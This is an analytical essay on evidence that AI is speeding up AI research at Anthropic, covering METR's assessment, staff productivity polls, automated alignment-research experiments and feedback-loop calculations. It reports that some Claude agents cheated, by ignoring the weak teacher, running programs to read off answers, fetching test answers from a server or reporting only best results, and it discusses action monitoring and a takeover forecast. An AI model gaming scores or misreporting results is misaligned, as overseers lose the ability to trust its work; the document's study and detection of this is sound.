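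Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have risen steeply since March. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

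The answers came partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR itself estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The next section examines that estimate.

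Employees can be right that they work 12 times faster even if the company as a whole moves only about twice as fast. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a model used to go to work that staff now do 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. If the waiting time hasn't changed, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8. So even if every employee judged their own uplift perfectly, the median would be a poor guide to how fast the next model arrives.

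### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes what its staff ask it to do in Claude Code. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic sorts the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

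In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

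This example also shows that a problem can count as "open-ended" merely because nobody knows the cause in advance. Anyone could recognise the right answer here because the jobs stopped crashing, but there is no such signal when choosing a research programme.

The judge can also be wrong. It grades only the session, not what happens to the code later, so a session could pass even if the engineer overlooked a mistake. Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder problems, which would make its improvement look smaller than it is, or they may learn which problems suit it, which would make the improvement look larger. Anthropic warns that such changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. It also reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the hardest tasks.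 This is useful supporting evidence because it is based on what people did, though staff may also check Claude's work less as they come to trust it.

A 50-point rise in six months is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the 76% figure is much less certain than the increase itself.

### Faster training code

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

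Measured in doublings of speed, Opus 4 achieved about 1.6, the human 2, and Mythos Preview 5.7. The gain from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview is large for eleven months on an unchanged test. But the test has a fixed goal and gives a score within minutes or hours, and this kind of work should be the easiest for AI to learn.

Anthropic explicitly warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. The possible speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier models, so it probably has much less waste left to remove.

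The human comparison is also limited, because it gives the time a skilled person needs to reach a fourfold improvement but not what that person could reach in a week or a month. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research, which is clearly true on this test over a working day.

### Choosing the next step

The measurements so far cover how well Claude carries out work that someone else chose. Anthropic's test of research judgement is more relevant to when AI development could continue without people.

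Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why training kept crashing or why a model scored low on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher followed a direction that temporarily sent the work off course, for a total of 129 moments.

Various Claude models then received only the work before the detour, and each proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's actual choice and picked the better one. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

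Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a score of 51% does not mean parity with human researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, and uses the human choice as a fixed yardstick for comparing one model with another.

Anthropic then checked the judge for bias by running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had already been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured Claude's writing style would have preferred Claude's suggestions in both sets.

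The 20% result also gives some idea of how far Claude is from replacing the researcher. Suppose every decision a researcher made was either a detour or a strong move, and the human won every comparison the model didn't. At 64% on the detours and 20% on the strong moves, the model would do better overall only if more than about two-thirds of the decisions were detours. Few working researchers go wrong that often. However, counting every comparison the model didn't win as a win for the human is harsh on Claude, because when the human chose well, the model may often have proposed much the same thing.

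Hindsight is also a problem, because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion to see whether it would lead to a detour too. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points either way. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such next-step decisions, so a model that gets better at them is getting closer to running an investigation alone. This fairly describes finding out why a training run crashes. But the test begins after someone has decided that the investigation is worth doing, and a researcher can make good decisions at every step of a project that should never have started. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal, and it is not much stronger evidence than that.

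### Agents with a research problem of their own

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude on a longer chain of decisions. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which came from the Anthropic Fellows programme, describes the experiment, in which Claude agents designed every trial in a study of weak supervisors and strong models.

The problem stands in for one that people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model acts as the teacher, and a larger model, the student, trains on what the teacher considers good answers, mistakes included. The method scores 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Anthropic calls this score the "performance gap recovered". The teacher had about half a billion weights, and the student about four billion.

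Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a place to write and run code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for its programs, and access to a server that scored the methods it submitted. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

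At eight hours a day for seven days, the two humans would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The comparison is therefore less impressive as a measure of skill, but the difference in hours matters less to a company that wants an answer soon and can start another hundred agents at any time.

Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to reweight the training data. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Imposing a detailed workflow also hurt their performance badly. When left to choose their own approach, they tended to run trials that needed few resources before committing to more demanding ones.

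The methods worked less well outside the chat tasks on which the agents had developed them. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems with which it trains its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea there, with a simple way of scoring, so the result may reflect the limits of the trial more than those of the method. But Anthropic also observed that its agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they are given, which suggests that the headline score of 0.97 partly reflects how well the nine agents learned the quirks of one small set-up.

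Some of the agents cheated, using tricks that raised their scores without showing how to supervise a stronger model. On the mathematics tasks, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student always to give that answer. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program and read off the result instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

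Anthropic suggests, based on the experiment, that agents that can run many cheap trials might make up for poor research taste with volume, stumbling on findings that a more discerning researcher would have reached directly. That seems right for this problem, which Anthropic deliberately picked as unusually well suited to automation, and where a server could quickly score each idea. Anthropic limits the claim in the same way in its technical write-up, where it says that automated research is already practical on "outcome-gradable problems" and that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

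### Ten alignment failures

A second experiment, in August 2026, had more problems, more human competitors and a test on a frontier model. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. Each already had public benchmarks, typically three to five.

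Claude worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model and tested it, then tried again. Claude was scored on how much of the "safety gap" it closed, meaning the distance between the model's starting score and a perfect one. The rules excluded any method that damaged the model's general abilities or copied Claude's own good behaviour directly into the model. A monitoring agent read every method before it ran.

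Claude's best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a benchmark Claude had never seen, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a clear improvement on the April experiment, in which the second-best method stopped working when the task changed to code.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of those runs, and the humans could not test a method and revise it. The best human method also did far better than the human average, and Anthropic says Claude's best method on deception performed only 20% better than it. Anthropic takes the study as support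 for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them, and doesn't regard it as a direct contest.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that the agents did no better when given human ideas as a starting direction. But for sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Claude improved it over many rounds. This fits Anthropic's view that most progress comes from trying things and fixing what breaks, but it doesn't support the idea that Claude can supply the rare new idea when known methods run out.

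The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a frontier model, an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's solution needed just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calculates that it was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal procedure.

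That ratio exaggerates what Anthropic could save. Its normal procedure must handle many kinds of behaviour that these benchmarks don't cover, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through, and the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Even so, a weaker Claude model did useful work on a stronger one at full scale, which the April experiment had failed to show.

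Anthropic again found cheating. It had learned that Claude could fetch the test answers from a remote server or report only its best results. It had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and Opus found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that Opus caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models.

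Honest mistakes could be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can go wrong even when no agent is trying to undermine it. The output could look compelling but contain a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. Benchmarks protect against this only as far as they measure the right thing, and much alignment research has no benchmark.

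Both experiments aimed to make AI safer, not more capable, so neither directly demonstrates recursive self-improvement. But they may understate how well the same approach would work on capabilities. Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems that are hard to score. An agent that improves quickly when a server grades its ideas should find many suitable problems in capabilities research, where goals such as a lower error rate or a faster program are easy to measure.

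### An index of automation

The experiments show what Claude can do when people set up a suitable problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures what Claude does in the company's ordinary work. The index rates pieces of AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from start to finish, given a high-level instruction and human supervision.

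Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the share was effectively nothing at the start of the year, but Anthropic's figure of under 1% is for February. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without people.

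"Leads" therefore means less than it seems to. A person still writes the instruction and watches the work, and may have spent weeks deciding what to ask for. Newspapers left this out when their headlines described Claude as "driving" a quarter of Anthropic's research.

The steep rise partly results from how the scale works. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when the human direction it needs falls below a certain level. If a new model needs slightly less direction on everything, many tasks can cross that level at once. About two-thirds of Anthropic's work was at AL3 in August, so the next figure could jump again without a comparable jump in Claude's ability. The share could also stay flat for a time while Claude became much better at the tasks it already led.

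The share of work that Claude leads also does not translate directly into a speed-up. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster than before, work overall would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise what Claude leads.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. This raises the same worry as the Claude judge in the earlier tests, but here there is no equivalent of the 127 strong moves to show which way the ratings are biased. Written records may also be a biased source, because they are likely to include a finished result but may omit the half hour someone spent thinking about whether to believe it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%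 of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method that would let other companies publish comparable numbers. The company describes the index as a prototype and plans to update it regularly.

Anthropic also reported with the index that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This is the closest real counterpart to the millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate, but that estimate assumed researchers equal to top human experts, and many of Anthropic's agents may be doing small chores. A monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute for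 AI research and development went to safety work, or 12% counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research takes a lot of human time and little compute.

METR saw scores for unreleased models and other internal data during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.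 He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

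## Whether AI is already accelerating AI progress

AI is probably already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic, but the best available calculation suggests that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. METR estimates that the pace of progress, or how quickly models improve, has roughly doubled at Anthropic. The strength of the loop is how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, and it is about 60% of what self-sustaining acceleration would require, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Both quantities are often confused with output per researcher, or how much more each person gets done with AI. Anthropic employees using the newest internal model estimate that they get about 12 times as much done with it.

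These numbers can all be right at once. Most of the dispute is about how to get from one to another.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' output have risen sharply in little more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study of experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools made them less productive. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI multiplied their productivity by 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's researchers estimated their own multiplier at about 4 in March, and by the autumn those with the newest internal model estimated it at 12.

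These figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 study measured the effect of AI, while the later figures are self-reports, and the people, tools and questions all changed in between. METR has also found that people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately. Cunningham and colleagues consider the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear, which seems right.

Even an accurate figure for researchers would overstate the gain in overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the redacted evidence, works backwards from METR's result to show by how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress by itself. Her calculation has three steps:

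1. Capabilities depend on software and training compute together. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
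3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need a larger boost just to maintain it, perhaps about 10 times.

If software and compute each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute's contribution stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double.

Cotra adds that a tenfold gain in this sense is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Giving each researcher a team of ten would achieve less, she says, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

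Her result is close to the 12 that staff reported, a match she finds surprisingly good, but the match is weak evidence. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, and it is very sensitive to how much experiments matter. Ho and Whitfill's best guess was that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. With that weight, the second step needs a cube instead of a square. The required gain then becomes 8 to 27 times before any allowance for harder ideas, a range that also includes the staff's figure.

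If AI has doubled the pace of progress, however, that counts against the strongest version of the compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting shares, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which would make a tripling of software progress hard to explain. The strength of this argument depends on how well METR established the doubling.

### METR's estimate of a doubling

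METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

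METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

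The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version, the AECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean the company has sped up by less than the 1.9 estimate suggests. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers less reliable.

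The change was hard to see from outside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument hard to sustain. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier system card (the technical report that accompanies a model's release), to about 1.9. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

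The evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test. It also depends on how the chart dates each model. An internal model appears as soon as training ends, whereas a public one may not appear until months later. If a chart dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, progress would seem to speed up at the end even if it hadn't.

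METR is confident that training compute, one possible cause of the acceleration, did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this estimate. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Employees told METR that the gains come mainly from AI helping people rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

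Anthropic's own statements were more cautious but not very different. According to Brinsa, in August it publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but acknowledged that the company might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

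In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. All these statements are compatible with a true value of about 1.9. They sound further apart than they are because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up due to AI, so the difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for the company's obligations, though it makes almost no difference to the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for an early warning.

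METR's estimate deserves more weight than the staff polls because it comes from an outside group with access to internal scores, and the benchmark evidence doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels. But it applies only to one company and to clearly specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report from the system cards that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues write that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Progress could therefore double on the kind of work benchmarks cover but speed up less on work that is harder to specify.

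METR also looked for reasons the acceleration might soon stop. It found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. It sees a significant risk that progress will get even faster.

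### How strong the loop would have to be

Whether progress keeps getting faster depends on how much each improvement in AI raises the rate of further improvement. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of this from public figures, using three factors:

loop strength = returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency

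The loop can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

Returns to research are the quantity r, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1.

The last factor, the number of ECI points gained for each unit of log efficiency, is about 6.5. This estimate is based on how ECI scores rise with training compute across models, on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute. A unit of log efficiency is a factor of about 2.7, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

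They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they worked out how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

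The estimate of the actual gain per point starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies at the time had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all, so the estimate sets uplift then at 1. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of 4. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

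If each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, the loop strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. If AI doubled algorithmic efficiency, the ECI score would rise by 4.5 points and research effort by about 47%. With r at 1, effort would have to double for the next doubling of efficiency to take the same time, so progress would slow unless the company also added people or chips. Under full automation effort would double, but today the gain is less than half as large because people still do an important part of the work.

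The result is sensitive to r. The following table is arithmetic with the same formula, keeping the gain at 9% per point.

| Returns to research (r) | Gain per point needed | Loop strength at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9. A value at the top of that range would reverse the conclusion, though their estimates leave out compute. In one of the newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, overall algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, that implies an r of 2.1.

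Effort may now be growing faster too, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept their estimate of effort growth at threefold because they don't know how large that share is and the efficiency figure they use dates from 2024.

Other errors probably make the 9% estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. If people supplied a third of that effort and compute the rest, a fourfold gain in their output would raise total effort about 1.6-fold. The gain per point would then be about 3% and the loop strength about 0.2. A smaller problem is that the staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Mythos Preview, while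 the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that gain to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest staff reports also suggest a rise, with self-reported uplift doubling within a few months, between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If those two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, the reports, taken at face value, would put the recent gain above the threshold. The gap would have to be even smaller if people supply only part of research effort. A Slack poll can't support a firm conclusion, but the example shows how a loop could look weak on average even after it had recently become strong.

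Progress can double while the loop is still below the threshold, just as Fermi's pile multiplied the neutrons fed into it before it reached its critical point. In the model behind the calculation, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress that outside inputs alone would produce, and a loop of strength 0.6 multiplies that pace by 2.5. These figures leave out growth in training compute, which would add to the effect. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a loop strength of about 0.6.

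If outside inputs keep growing steadily and the loop stays below 1, progress should settle at a new, higher rate. If the loop is above 1, the rate should keep rising. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell which is happening, particularly when AI was not the only cause at the start. Another year at about twice the old pace would suggest that the loop is still below 1. A rise to three or four times the old pace, without matching growth in staff or chips, would be much stronger evidence that it is above 1.

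### Naam's case for a weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid AI progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing the same.

In the earlier formula, Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of this gap could come from how much credit each calculation gives to AI's help. With r at 1, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 raised total research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6, not 4. A fourfold gain for people who supply a third of the effort would produce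 about the same result. A lower r could also explain some or all of the gap.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog noahpinion, summarises the reasons Naam gives in his article, which the blog also published. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Because research has diminishing returns, each gain in AI capability should add less speed than the last. Faster progress will also require exponentially more compute and money. And there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

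METR's report, two months later, weakened the last of these reasons, at least for Anthropic, but the others still stand. If AI can complete only short pieces of research, the remaining human work limits how much a better model adds, which is a reason to expect a low gain per point. Diminishing returns lower r. But Naam expects each capability gain to add less speed than the last, which conflicts with reports from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift have been rising faster as the models improve. Either the staff are increasingly overestimating AI's help, or AI has not yet reached the stage where its help levels off.

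Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more. Using an economic model of recursive self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Harder-to-find ideas do make an explosion less likely, but they don't rule one out, and the cost per unit of progress rose during a period when people supplied nearly all of the labour.

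The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses mathematics to argue the other way. AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is unusually good at, where a very persistent system can find many easy gains that people have missed. If so, AI's contribution to research could jump suddenly after looking small for years. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from today's partial automation. Many easy gains would produce a burst of progress, but whether it continued after AI had used them up would again depend on r.

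### What forecasters expect

Before 2026, most forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave it 8%. The doubling METR measured at Anthropic doesn't meet that condition, because it is smaller and based on benchmark scores at one company, but it makes those probabilities look low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

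Other forecasts estimate when AI research could be automated, but not how fast progress would then be. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Benjamin Todd got an earlier date by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. That trend is a weak basis for a date because it rests on six months of data from a scale on which many tasks can cross a threshold at once.

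Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better AI speeding up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. A simple extrapolation, which she calls "naive", reaches superintelligence within a year. It holds only if each speed-up causes another at least as large. In her own calculation, researchers need ever more help from AI just to keep progress at its new pace, which could make each speed-up smaller than the last.

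METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published an update that distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research and development from one that can do all digital tasks, a much broader ability that could arrive later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with the group about how likely full automation of AI research and development is in 2027, and puts the chance a little below 50%. He adds that a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted date a long way. He also says some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline when it is only a possibility.

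Paul Christiano's view is especially notable because he had long argued for a gradual take-off. thezvi reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is only a partial reversal, because he always expected runaway growth eventually, and METR's findings at Anthropic roughly match his prediction that AI of middling research ability would come first. But he had also expected warning signs in the world economy, which have not yet appeared.

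## What Anthropic's plans assume

Anthropic expects AI to take over most AI research, speeding up AI progress. It also prepares for a fast self-improvement loop that people might not be able to control. But its main forecasts don't include a sudden jump, and neither its safety rules nor its business depends on one.

Anthropic's precautions are a poor guide to what it predicts. A company can sensibly prepare for something it thinks unlikely, and a safety rule has to take effect before the danger arrives. People often miss the difference between precautions and predictions because Anthropic discusses both under the heading of recursive self-improvement.

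### Three futures

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described three ways the next few years could go. In the first, the trend stalls. Curves that look exponential might flatten into S-curves, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress would then need a new idea as important as the transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short, or an outside shock could cut the supply of either.

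Anthropic expects large changes even in this case, because most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Defenders, who used to struggle to find flaws, now struggle to fix them fast enough.

Anthropic includes the stall "for completeness" and doesn't think it likely, because everything it can measure has followed the same curve without bending. But an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it nears its bend, so the lack of a bend so far doesn't show how far away one is. A stall would most likely come from AI lacking the judgement to choose goals, which is also the ability Anthropic measures least well. A stall is unlikely only if progress can go a long way without that judgement, as Anthropic argues it can.

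Anthropic says "we're likely heading into" the second future, in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people set research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic warns that governments could use the same productivity to watch whole populations, and that propagandists could tailor manipulation to each individual.

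Those staffing ratios are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own reasoning that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep that share and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's law caps the overall gain at 100 times for a 1% share and about 11 times for a 9% share. At 1%, a company of 100 could at best match one of 10,000. To match one of 100,000, it would have to cut the human share to 0.1%.

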